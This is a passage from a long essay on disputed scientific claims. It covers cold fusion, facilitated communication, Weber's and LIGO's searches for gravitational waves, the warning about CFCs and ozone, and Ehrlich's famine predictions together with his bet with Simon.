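ARPA-E, the US government agency that funds risky energy research, tried to break this deadlock. In 2021 it acknowledged that nobody had a cold fusion experiment that worked on demand, and it later gave about $10 million to eight projects. It asked researchers to concentrate on detecting radiation, because small errors can easily look like excess heat, and even a correct heat measurement does not show that the source is nuclear. It wanted a single "reference experiment" that any competent laboratory could repeat.

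Two recent results have revived public interest in cold fusion. In August 2025, Curtis Berlinguette, the chemist who had led the Google-funded team, reported with colleagues in *Nature* that electrochemistry could increase the rate of fusion in palladium. They fired deuterium ions at one side of a palladium target, which caused some fusion, and then used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium in from the other side. The fusion rate rose by 15 per cent, about what one might expect when the beam has more deuterium to hit. Physicists have produced fusion by firing deuterium at solid targets since 1934, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025). The device produces about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts it uses, according to Nature Asia.

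The other, stranger result comes from *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Communications* published in July 2026. The team fired much slower ions at palladium and titanium foils while loading the foils with deuterium. Theory predicts that the fusion rate falls steeply as the ions slow down, but the measured rate levelled off below 2.5 kiloelectronvolts (keV). At 0.25 keV, the lowest energy tested, they measured more than 10¹⁸ times as much fusion as theory predicts for bare nuclei. They suggest two explanations, neither of them established yet. Electrons in the metal may partly shield the nuclei from each other's repulsion, and defects in the metal may trap deuterium close together.

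The factor of 10¹⁸ does not vindicate cold fusion, because the predicted rate is so close to zero that even this multiple of it is tiny. Karahadian and colleagues say it is many orders of magnitude too low for producing energy. The ions were also far from cold, since 0.25 keV is about ten thousand times the typical energy of an atom's motion at room temperature. When the team switched off the beam but kept loading deuterium into the metal, which is roughly what Fleischmann and Pons did, the signal fell to the background level.

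These experiments therefore support the claim that a metal can change fusion rates by much more than the standard calculations predict, at least for slow ions. They do not support the claims that fusion happens in palladium without a beam, that it caused the heat in 1989, or that it could power anything. Ball says in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the 2025 result vindicated Berlinguette's team. That is fair if he means their modest claim that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying, but the result does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons.

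Messinger and colleagues go further and think it highly probable that the early critics threw away interesting new science. They take the foil experiment as an early sign that ARPA-E's programme has succeeded. They openly call their history partisan, and two of them belong to a team that ARPA-E funds. Other laboratories may well come to repeat the foil experiment as a standard, but it would be a reference experiment for fusion with an ion beam.

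The status of the original claim had changed little by late 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes a thriving research programme that uses exotic atoms and will not solve the energy crisis. Reports of excess heat still come mainly from believers. In *Cold Fusion & LENR* (Ventura, 2026), an interview on a sympathetic website, the French physicist Jean-Paul Biberian reports getting 10 watts of excess heat from 10 grams of metal powder at close to 1,000°C in his home laboratory. He has worked on the subject for three decades and now plans a 100-watt version. An outside laboratory with a good calorimeter could test this claim fairly cheaply if he supplied the powder.

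### Who is typing?

Facilitated communication has survived for almost as long, but for different reasons. A helper, called a facilitator, supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person points to letters or types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Melbourne in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, a professor of education at Syracuse University, introduced it to the United States around 1990 for people with autism. Children whose teachers had thought they could not read appeared to type sentences, schoolwork and poems. Biklen argued that autism had affected their control of movement and not their understanding, so they only needed someone to steady the hand.

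Ordinary use of the method cannot show who is choosing the letters, because the facilitator usually hears the question and knows a plausible answer. An experimenter can find out with a simple blind test. The experimenter shows the client and the facilitator different pictures, without letting either see the other's, and asks the client to type what is in the picture. Suppose the client sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup. The answer should be "key" if the client is the author, while an answer of "cup" came from the facilitator.

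Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 1993. They ran it at the O. D. Heck Developmental Center in New York State, where staff already used the method and many believed in it. Twelve clients with autism took part with nine facilitators. In 180 trials that could have shown real communication, no client typed the right answer when the facilitator had not seen the same picture. Several typed the name of the picture that only the facilitator had seen. Michael Eberlin and colleagues tested 21 adolescents with ten facilitators in another study that year and also found no sign that the method worked.

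This evidence is much stronger than the early failures to replicate cold fusion. If clients could answer correctly even one time in twenty, the chance of 180 failures in a row would be about one in ten thousand (0.95¹⁸⁰). That slightly overstates the case, because the trials involved only twelve people and were not fully independent. Nobody could object that the experimenters had used the wrong materials, because the clients and facilitators already seemed to communicate well together. Like Wood and Rousseau, the experimenters also explained the positive results, which came from the facilitators writing the messages.

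Most facilitators did not know that they were doing the typing themselves. People can make small, purposeful movements without noticing, as they do with a Ouija board. In a 1998 experiment, Cheryl Burgess and colleagues taught 40 university students to facilitate for a woman who was pretending to be disabled, and gave the students different information about her life. Most of the typed answers matched what that student had been told, yet most of the students believed the woman had written them.

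### What families and facilitators had to lose

For a parent, accepting the test results was far worse than never having tried the method. Many parents had waited years for a first conversation with their child, and the messages told them that the child was intelligent, understood everything and loved them. If the facilitator had written the messages, the parents lost the person they thought they had come to know. In Bénabou's model of denial, people are most tempted to ignore bad news when accepting it would be very painful, as it would be for these parents.

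Facilitators also had to face what they might have done to other people. Some messages accused parents of sexual abuse, and authorities took children from their homes and prosecuted relatives as a result. In the early 1990s, Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, facilitated such messages from a teenage girl, who had to leave her family while the court investigated. The court brought in Howard Shane, a communication specialist from Boston, who showed Boynton and the girl different pictures and asked them about things only the girl had seen. The answers were right only when Boynton knew them.

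Boynton had felt certain that the girl was moving her own hand. In a 2012 article subtitled *Confessions of a former facilitator*, she says that the tests changed her mind. She found the results devastating, but she stopped using the method, persuaded her school to drop it, and later became one of its most active critics. Staff at the O. D. Heck center also gave up the method after their own test. These people had as much at stake as other facilitators, but they had taken part in the tests themselves, so they could not easily blame an incompetent facilitator or a hostile experimenter.

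Biklen and other leaders of the movement rejected the tests, arguing that testing makes clients anxious and damages the trust the method depends on, and that people with autism may have particular trouble finding the names of things. Anxiety could explain blank or garbled answers, but not why a client would correctly name a picture that only the facilitator had seen. Supporters could also point to some positive studies, such as one from 1996 in which some of 43 students improved, after weeks of practice, at typing words their facilitators had not seen. Mark Mostert's 2001 review found that the positive results came mostly from studies with weak controls, while the well-controlled studies kept finding that facilitators were writing the messages.

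The supporters' best reply is that a few people who began with a facilitator now type without anyone touching them. A person who types alone, with no helper giving cues, is the author, and no picture test is needed to show it. These cases also show that specialists can badly underestimate someone who does not speak. But they cannot show that the earlier messages were authentic or that the method taught the person to type, and they are not evidence about the many people who still need a helper after years of practice.

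### Letterboards and telepathy

Facilitated communication now competes with newer methods, mainly the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate. In both, the helper usually holds up a letter board and does not touch the person pointing. The helper can still influence the answer by moving the board slightly, giving encouragement at the right moment or deciding which letter the person meant. When Ralf Schlosser and colleagues reviewed the research on rapid prompting in 2019, they found no study good enough to show whether it worked. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association had advised against both rapid prompting and facilitated communication in 2018.

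Supporters have some newer evidence from the psychologist Vikram Jaswal and colleagues. In 2020 they tracked the eyes of nine letterboard users, who usually looked at a letter before pointing to it. This suggests that the helper was not simply dragging or steering them to letters at random. But the helper held the board and could have influenced which letter they looked at. A 2024 study avoided this problem by asking 31 non-speaking autistic people to tap letters as they lit up on a tablet. They tapped faster when the letters spelled out a sentence they had just heard than when the order was meaningless, which suggests that many of them knew something about spelling. If the finding holds up, it would give schools a reason to teach more non-speaking children to read. But someone who can spell is not necessarily the author of a particular message. A picture test would show authorship directly,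 and the leading organisations behind these methods have generally discouraged such tests.

The methods recently reached a large audience through *The Telepathy Tapes*, a podcast that began in 2024 and briefly topped the American charts. It presents non-speaking autistic children who can apparently read their parents' minds. In typical demonstrations, a parent sees a number or word that the child has not seen, and the child then spells it correctly with the parent nearby, often holding the board or touching the child. As in the 1993 study by Wheeler and colleagues, the answers match what the helper knows. The podcast's makers treat this as evidence of telepathy instead of asking whether the helper is the author.

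### Why two of the four ideas survived

Polywater's supporters accepted a decisive test, but N-rays died out even though Blondlot never accepted Wood's result. Whether the other people involved could easily leave mattered more than whether supporters accepted such a test. Most of the physicists who had seen N-rays, and most of the chemists who had made polywater, had other work to return to and lost little by admitting a mistake.

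Cold fusion survived partly because no failed experiment could be decisive. Even its inventors said the recipe worked only some of the time, so any null result could be blamed on the palladium. Facilitated communication had a cheap and decisive test by 1993, but survived because the people with the most influence over it refused to accept the results. A funder should treat the two groups differently. Cold fusion researchers may honestly be unable to provide a reliable experiment, and it can be reasonable to spend a limited amount of money looking for one, as Google did. Promoters of a letterboard method could arrange a picture test in an afternoon, so they need a very good reason for not having done it.

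Separate institutions helped cold fusion and facilitated communication to last. Polywater researchers published in the same journals as everyone else, so people who had read about the discovery soon read the evidence of contamination by sweat. Cold fusion had its own meetings, journals and donors, and facilitated communication had an institute at Syracuse and a network of training workshops. It is hard to tell how much these institutions helped the ideas survive, because people whose colleagues have shut them out naturally set up their own. According to Goodstein, mainstream scientists were partly responsible for cold fusion's isolation, which removed the outside criticism that might have corrected the believers.

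Facilitated communication also has a steady supply of new supporters. Few young physicists choose cold fusion, but every year thousands of parents learn that their child may never speak, and most have never heard of the 1993 tests. They meet other families who say a letterboard changed everything. Families who try it and see no result have little reason to say so publicly, so new parents mostly hear from families who believe it worked.

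## Why did one search for gravitational waves fail and another succeed?

Polywater and facilitated communication differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference explains why one of them survived. Two searches for gravitational waves are easier to compare, because they looked for the same thing and the second grew out of the first. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced in 1969 that he had detected the waves, but by 1975 nearly all other physicists had concluded he was wrong. In 2015 a much larger project, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), detected a wave that physicists soon accepted as real.

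Gravitational waves are ripples in space that spread out from accelerating masses, and Einstein predicted them in 1916. A passing wave slightly stretches everything in one direction and squeezes it at right angles to that. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016) reports that the wave detected in 2015 changed lengths by at most one part in 10²¹. For LIGO's 4-kilometre arms, that is about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

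### Weber's bars

Weber built large aluminium cylinders that would ring if a gravitational wave of the right frequency, about 1,660 cycles a second, passed through them. Heat and local disturbances also make such a bar vibrate, so a jump in one bar is little evidence of a wave. Weber ran bars in Maryland and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres apart, and looked for moments when both jumped at once. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660‐Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969) gives 17 significant coincidences in the first three months of that year. According to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010), by 1973 he was claiming about seven more coincidences a day than chance would produce, with a peak towards the centre of the galaxy.

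He was a serious experimenter. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) describes how he and Joel Sinsky used the gravity of a vibrating bar in a separate vacuum tank to make a detector vibrate, which showed that the detector could respond to a changing gravitational field.

But the waves Weber reported were implausibly strong. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) puts their strain, the fraction by which they changed lengths, at about 10⁻¹⁶, or 100,000 times that of the wave detected in 2015. Energy grows with the square of the strain, so at the same frequency Weber's waves would have carried ten billion times as much. Lindley explains in *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* that there would have had to be a great many nearby events on the scale of supernovae. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, told the news service Inside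 Science that a universe that gave off waves so strong would have disappeared billions of years ago.

An unknown source might still have existed, and about ten groups thought Weber's claim worth testing with their own detectors. None could confirm it. By the mid-1970s, some of their detectors were much more sensitive than his (*Terrestrial Laser Interferometers*, 2021).

*Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) summarises other mistakes that physicists found in Weber's analysis. Weber admitted that an error in a computer program had produced false coincidences between his two bars. He also reported coincidences with another laboratory's detector, but the two laboratories had recorded their times in different time zones, so the matching readings were four hours apart and no wave could have caused them. Weber had accidentally tested his method under conditions where it should have found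 nothing, as Wood did deliberately when he removed Blondlot's prism.

Weber was careful to measure how many coincidences chance produced. He shifted one bar's record in time, so that no real wave could line up in both, and counted the matches that remained. But he also had to choose a threshold, the size a jump had to reach before it counted, and his critics accused him of adjusting it until the result looked best. Garwin and his colleague James Levine showed in a computer simulation that such adjustments could produce an apparent signal from noise alone. Suppose an experimenter tries ten thresholds, and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving an impressive result by luck. If the ten results were independent, at least one would look impressive about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Results from the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

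Weber denied the charge. In 1976 he and his colleagues published results for a range of thresholds, and most of them showed an excess. The next year he wrote that he had not directly taken part in processing the data since 1972, and that his group checked its analysis by occasionally adding false signals. These were good precautions, but Franklin found that nobody answered either paper. Franklin also suggests that the only way to check the claim about thresholds may have been to let another physicist reanalyse Weber's data.

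Weber defended his detections until he died in 2000. In the 1980s he also claimed that a crystal small enough to hold in one hand could detect neutrinos, particles that normally pass through the whole Earth. Several theorists explained why this was impossible. Weber's reputation had by then stopped people from reading his replies about gravitational waves, but two physicists still built an experiment in 1992 to test the neutrino claim, and they saw no effect.

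### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied the dispute for decades, doubted that the evidence alone could have settled it. A good detector finds gravitational waves if they are there and finds nothing if they are not. But physicists can't tell whether a detector is good without knowing whether the waves are there, and they need a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. Weber's supporters could say that the other detectors were bad because they missed the waves, and his critics could say that his was bad because it found them. In Collins's view, scientists escape the circle by negotiation, which depends partly on their careers and interests.

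Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, replied that the critics had escaped it by calibration and cross-checking. They sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's method of analysis failed to detect such pulses, whether he or his critics used it. Weber answered that real waves might last longer than the test pulses, and that his method was better at finding long ones. So the critics applied his method to their own data, searched for long pulses, and still found nothing. They also exchanged data and programs to make sure that this result wasn't due to a mistake in one laboratory.

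Collins objected that physicists had calibrated with artificial pulses because nobody had a real gravitational wave to use. That is true, but it helps Weber only if a real wave affects a bar in a way the pulse does not. In 1970 Weber speculated that a wave might release energy already stored in the metal. Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this by sending in pulses too weak to detect unless stored energy amplified them. They saw no amplification in two months. A determined defender could have kept inventing reasons to doubt the calibration, so Collins is right that no rule forced anyone to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) grants that physicists applied no formal rule but calls their judgment reasoned, and the details support this.

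The regress is a more serious problem for cold fusion, because researchers can calibrate their calorimeters but have no electrode known to work.

### Paying for LIGO

Rainer Weiss, a physicist at MIT, thought of the idea behind LIGO while teaching a course on relativity. According to Bartusiak (2000) in *Dissonant Chords*, he asked his students how a passing wave would change the distances between three masses in an L shape, and realised that lasers might be able to measure the change. In this kind of instrument, a laser beam splits in two, travels down both arms of the L, reflects off mirrors and recombines. The two beams normally cancel out, but if one arm becomes slightly longer than the other, some light gets through. Weber had also thought of this but hadn't published it. In a study from 1971 and 1972, Weiss added a list of the main sources of noise that could hide or imitate a wave,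 with a way to control each one.

LIGO needed far more money than Weber's bars. *Searching for gravity waves with interferometers*, an early report in Physics Today, projected a cost of $50 to $60 million. By 1991 the proposal had reached $211 million, and many astronomers objected. Jeremiah Ostriker of Princeton thought the country should wait for a cheaper and more reliable method. Tony Tyson of Bell Labs, who had co-written a review of the failed attempts to confirm Weber's results, told a congressional committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough. According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which was asking for the money, blamed scientists for helping Congress cut it.

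Congress nearly ended LIGO twice. Inside Science's *How To Kill A Gravitational Wave* (2016) describes a 1990 hearing where one member asked what the great loss would be if nobody built it. The NSF got $500,000 that year to keep the work going, and in 1991 the House voted to prohibit construction. The project recovered after the NSF chose sites in Louisiana and Washington State, whose representatives then supported it, largely because it would bring jobs. It eventually cost about $1.1 billion. Although LIGO was a good bet, the vote that saved it is not evidence that Congress could recognise good research bets.

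### Years of finding nothing

LIGO's leaders planned to reach the necessary sensitivity in stages. A prototype at Caltech with arms 40 metres long had detected nothing since 1980, and the Los Angeles Times' *Caltech, MIT Join in Project* reported in 1988 that the full-sized instruments should be 100 times as sensitive. The first full-sized instruments began searching in 2002, with a target sensitivity of one part in 10²¹. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* says that this first generation might "only be barely sensitive enough". Tyson's objection was therefore largely correct for the first instruments Congress was asked to build.

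The first generation of detectors ran, with interruptions, until 2010 and found no waves. LIGO and its partners, including the Virgo detector in Italy, published these results as upper limits on how often pairs of dead stars or black holes merge. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports limits that were still 100 to 1,000 times higher than the rates astronomers expected.

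On these figures, the lack of detections counted very little against the project. When a search finds nothing, the upper limit at 90 per cent confidence is roughly the merger rate that would have produced 2.3 detections on average, because the chance of seeing none would then be 10 per cent (e⁻²·³). If the true rate was 100 to 1,000 times lower than that limit, the expected number of detections was between 0.002 and 0.02. Finding nothing was therefore at least 97 per cent likely even if the theory was right.

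The same arithmetic made the second generation, Advanced LIGO, a real test. It was meant to be ten times as sensitive, so it could detect the same merger ten times as far away. It would therefore cover 1,000 times the volume of space and should find roughly 2 to 20 mergers in the same observing time. Before the new detectors were built, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration wrote that they would "certainly find the waves". LIGO's supporters could calculate how sensitive the next instrument had to be, so several years at full sensitivity without a detection would have been very hard for them to explain. Supporters of a failing idea often say that the next instrument will find the effect, but they can seldom make such a calculation.

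They also had good evidence that the waves existed. Since the 1970s, astronomers had watched two dead stars orbiting each other lose energy at the rate that gravitational waves should carry it away. The remaining uncertainties were how often detectable mergers happen and whether anyone could build the instrument.

### The Big Dog

LIGO's scientists knew how easily they could fool themselves. *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017) describes a 2003 search in which the team fixed its methods and threshold before looking at the results. One event passed, but it turned out to be the noise of a propeller plane over the site in Washington State, where private planes are not allowed to fly. The microphones had recorded the plane clearly, but nobody had thought to write a rule for excluding planes. The team then argued at length about whether it could remove the event afterwards,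 since the fixed rules were meant to prevent it from deciding case by case what to exclude.

From 2007, the collaboration also used blind injections to test whether its analysts could find a signal. A few members could secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a wave, and the rest did not know when or whether this would happen. This gave everyone a reason to doubt any signal they found, however much they wanted it to be real.

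On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded a signal that looked like two black holes or neutron stars spiralling together. The scientists called it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. They alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at that part of the sky, and spent six months looking for other explanations for the signal.

To estimate how often noise alone would produce something as strong, the team used Weber's method on a much larger scale. They shifted the two detectors' records against each other by every possible multiple of five seconds, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of data containing no real coincidences. Noise matched the signal about once in 40,000 years. Because the team had searched in six categories, any of which could have produced a false alarm, they raised the estimated rate about sixfold, to once in 7,000 years.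 Weber's critics thought his choice of thresholds required the same correction.

The collaboration wrote a paper announcing evidence for a detection, a separate committee checked it, and the members voted unanimously that it was ready. On 14 March 2011, the leaders opened an envelope in front of 300 people in California and another 100 watching by video, and revealed that the signal was false.

The test showed that the people who inserted the signal, known as the Big Dog, had used old software with two errors. They had meant it to look like a signal from a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky. The analysts found it anyway, but they had to decide how to treat it in the statistics. When they shifted one detector's records relative to the other's, the Big Dog sometimes lined up with noise and made false alarms look more common. Leaving it in was the cautious choice, because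 removing it meant assuming that it was real. They left it in when calculating the published figure, and had already settled the question by the time a real signal came.

### The signal of 2015

Advanced LIGO recorded its first wave on 14 September 2015, almost exactly five years after the Big Dog. The signal reached Louisiana about 7 milliseconds before Washington State, rose in frequency for a fifth of a second, and matched the predicted pattern for two merging black holes of about 36 and 29 times the mass of the sun. Many of the scientists suspected that it was another injection. Their leaders told them there had been none, and they checked the records of the equipment that would have made one. They also considered sabotage, but according to Weinstein they could not work out how to do it without leaving traces.

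Abbott and colleagues estimated that noise would produce a signal that strong less than once in 203,000 years. The chance of it happening in the 16 days of data they analysed was about 2 in 10 million, a significance of more than 5.1 standard deviations (5.1σ). A second search, which assumed no particular wave shape, also found the signal, at 4.6σ. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) used three times as much data and raised the 5.1σ figure to 5.3σ.

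None of these numbers is the probability that the wave was real. As Weinstein points out, if gravitational waves did not exist, any signal would have to be noise, however improbable. The orbiting stars were already strong evidence that the waves existed, and further detections soon left almost no doubt. According to a news article reposted by Portside, there were more than 300 detections in the following decade.

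LIGO's searches were not strictly blind. The team has to look at signals within minutes to alert astronomers, and it often discovers new kinds of noise that it must deal with afterwards. Weinstein concedes that a purist would not call this a true blind analysis.

### Would LIGO's methods have saved Weber?

A threshold fixed in advance and a committee from outside his laboratory would probably have kept Weber from making his false claim. The fixed threshold would have removed the main suspicion about his results, and the committee might have caught the programming error and the confusion over time zones before he published. A predicted signal size would have helped too. LIGO's analysts could compare a candidate signal with detailed calculations of what merging black holes should produce. No known source could produce what Weber saw, so he could not use the size or shape of his signals to check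 them, and existing calculations suggested that his bars should have detected nothing.

But better methods would not have let him find a real wave. Other groups spent decades improving his design and cooled one-tonne bars to within thousandths of a degree of absolute zero. They never made a confirmed detection, and the last of them had stopped taking data by 2016.

Had Weber been honest, he would therefore have published null results for thirty years, and the search might have ended with him. Instead, his mistaken announcement persuaded many other groups to build detectors. Tyson and his co-author rejected Weber's detections in their 1978 review, but wrote that none of this research would have been happening without him. Drever, whose team tested Weber's theory of stored energy, later led the early work on LIGO with Weiss.

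## How did past warnings of global catastrophe turn out?

Physicists who doubted that Weber had detected gravitational waves could build better detectors and wait. People warned of a catastrophe may not be able to wait, because the damage may be irreversible by the time the evidence is conclusive. Warnings are also harder to judge afterwards. If people act on one and nothing terrible happens, it is hard to tell whether the threat was imaginary or the action worked. A list of past warnings of human extinction, whether from war, disease or AI, can never include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it.

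Two famous warnings had very different outcomes. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted enormous famines, and in 1974 two chemists predicted that common industrial gases would damage the ozone layer.

### A threat nobody had observed

The chemists were Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, and the gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers valued CFCs because they are nonflammable, nontoxic and barely reactive. By 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, people were buying 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year.

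CFCs are so stable that they stay in the air for decades. Rain does not wash them out, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom can then take part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The second frees the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

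Molina and Rowland also explained why waiting would make the damage worse. The air already held about five years' worth of CFC production. If the gases last 40 to 150 years, releasing them at a constant rate would eventually raise the amount to 40 to 150 years' worth, roughly 10 to 30 times as much. CFCs also take years to drift upwards, so any ozone loss that scientists detected would probably keep growing for some time after production stopped.

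The industry's main objection was that nobody had observed any ozone loss. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory an unproven hypothesis. Other critics said that volcanoes emit far more chlorine than CFCs do, but rain washes out most of that chlorine before it reaches the stratosphere. The lack of any measured loss was a fair reason not to accept the theory fully, but the damage would last so long that it was a poor reason to wait. DuPont did commit itself to a test, promising in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were endangering health by depleting ozone.

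Over the next decade, evidence for the mechanism grew, but estimates of its effect kept changing. Balloon flights in 1976 found chlorine monoxide (ClO), the product of the first reaction, in the stratosphere. The same year, Rowland and Molina showed that some of the chlorine would end up in a compound called chlorine nitrate, which seemed to make the chlorine less dangerous. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that the world would eventually lose about 7 per cent of its ozone. It raised the estimate to more than 16 per cent in 1979, then lowered it to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but by the early 1980s DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes. A sensible outsider in 1984 could have concluded that the warning was right in principle but exaggerated.

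### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

Chlorine was one of several possible causes. Some scientists thought that air containing little ozone was rising from below, and others blamed nitrogen compounds produced by a peak in solar activity. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed an explanation based on chlorine. The Antarctic stratosphere gets so cold in winter that thin clouds form there, and chlorine compounds that are normally harmless to ozone, including chlorine nitrate, react on the surface of the cloud particles. This releases chlorine gas, which sunlight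 splits into atoms in spring. Earlier models had missed the effect because they included only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland's 1974 calculations had also left out reactions on particles, though the two chemists had noted that scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine reacts on particles in the stratosphere.

In August and September 1987, NASA tested these explanations by flying a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the hole. Its instruments found at least a hundred times as much chlorine monoxide inside the hole as outside it at the same height. In late August, the chlorine monoxide was already high but most of the ozone was still there. By mid-September, much of the ozone had gone, and along the plane's path ozone dropped almost exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. Rising air could have lowered the ozone but would not have produced this pattern.

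Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before NASA announced the results. It committed them to halving CFC production by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a ban. In March 1988, after an international review found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Molina and Rowland were right about the cause of ozone loss, but neither they nor the scientists who built on their work foresaw where the loss would be worst or how fast it would come. The average global loss stayed at a few per cent, while at some heights over Antarctica nearly all the ozone disappeared each spring. The industry was right that the models were uncertain, but it treated the uncertainty as a reason to worry less, even though an unknown reaction could just as easily make the loss worse.

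### The famine that did not come

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) was much more certain than the chemists. The book opens with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over", and Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death whatever anyone did. In the first edition, he wrote that this would happen in the 1970s. In the revised edition of 1971, he added the 1980s and predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s, and that the world's death rate would rise substantially.

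His reasoning was simple, and the evidence available in 1968 gave good reason to worry. A population that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, and many poor countries were growing faster. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food supply in that time just to keep people as badly fed as before. Medicine and insecticides had cut death rates quickly, while birth rates had stayed high. In Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), for example, the annual death rate fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954. Then India's harvests failed in 1965 and 1966, and the United States shipped a quarter of its own wheat crop there in a single year.

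Deaths from famine then fell sharply. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which counts famines that killed more than 100,000 people, puts the toll at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Ehrlich's minimum forecast implied 100 million deaths in the 1970s alone. A single famine in China between 1959 and 1961 caused about 30 million of the earlier deaths, but even without it, the average fell from about a million deaths a year to less than 200,000. The improvement may not last, since famine deaths have risen again in recent years.

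The comparison is a little unfair to Ehrlich because these figures leave out people who die of chronic malnutrition, often from a disease that a well-fed person would survive. Ehrlich had these deaths in mind too, and he cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year. By that count, the forecast of ten million a year required no increase. But his forecast of a rising death rate covered all causes of death, and it was clearly wrong, because the world's death rate fell by roughly a quarter between 1970 and 1990.

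Even the famines that did happen mostly had other causes. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) attributes most recent ones to war and the abuse of political power. In Bangladesh in 1974, food prices soared after floods even though there was no less food per person. Apparently, people expected a shortage and bought or hoarded food.

Ehrlich's biggest mistake was about farming. Plant breeders had developed new varieties of wheat and rice that produced much more grain. He knew about them but wrote that even their keenest supporters thought they could gain "only a decade or two". A few lines later he admitted that it was too soon to judge the new varieties' potential, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the battle was over. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that high-yielding varieties raised yields in developing countries by 44 per cent between 1965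 and 2010. It also finds that they raised incomes and slowed population growth. It estimates that introducing them ten years later would have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010, so the new crops did more than postpone the problem.

The average number of children per woman has also fallen, from more than five in the 1960s to 2.3, according to bne IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*. In 1971 Ehrlich had seen no sign of such a change in poor countries. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 per cent chance that the world's population will peak this century. But the world still added more than 700 million people in the 1970s, about as many as Ehrlich expected, so larger harvests explain much better than smaller families why the decade passed without mass starvation.

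### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought population growth was good for humanity, because more people would have more ideas. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet on whether they would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. If the inflation-adjusted price of this $1,000 basket had risen after ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it had fallen, they would pay him.

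All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07, the sum given in Human Progress' *Luck or insight*. In a journal article with the same title, Pooley and Tupy (2020) put the fall in the metals' real price at 36 per cent. The two figures are consistent because inflation alone would have raised the metals' price to nearly $1,600, but they still cost about $1,000.

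Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, worked out who would have won the bet in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst. Most of the periods overlap, which weakens this evidence. The period starting in 1950, for example, shares nine of its ten years with the one starting in 1951, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues also mention an earlier study, which found that Simon would have won a bet over the whole century and, by large margins, bets over five of its ten decades.

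The bet was a poor test of either man's view. Metal prices also depend on recessions, wars and cartels, and the price of tin fell partly because an international agreement that had supported it collapsed in 1985. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, not whether resources in general are running out. Most importantly, metal prices are little help in predicting whether people will starve. Famine statistics test Ehrlich's forecast directly, and his forecast for the 1970s would have been just as wrong if he had won the bet.

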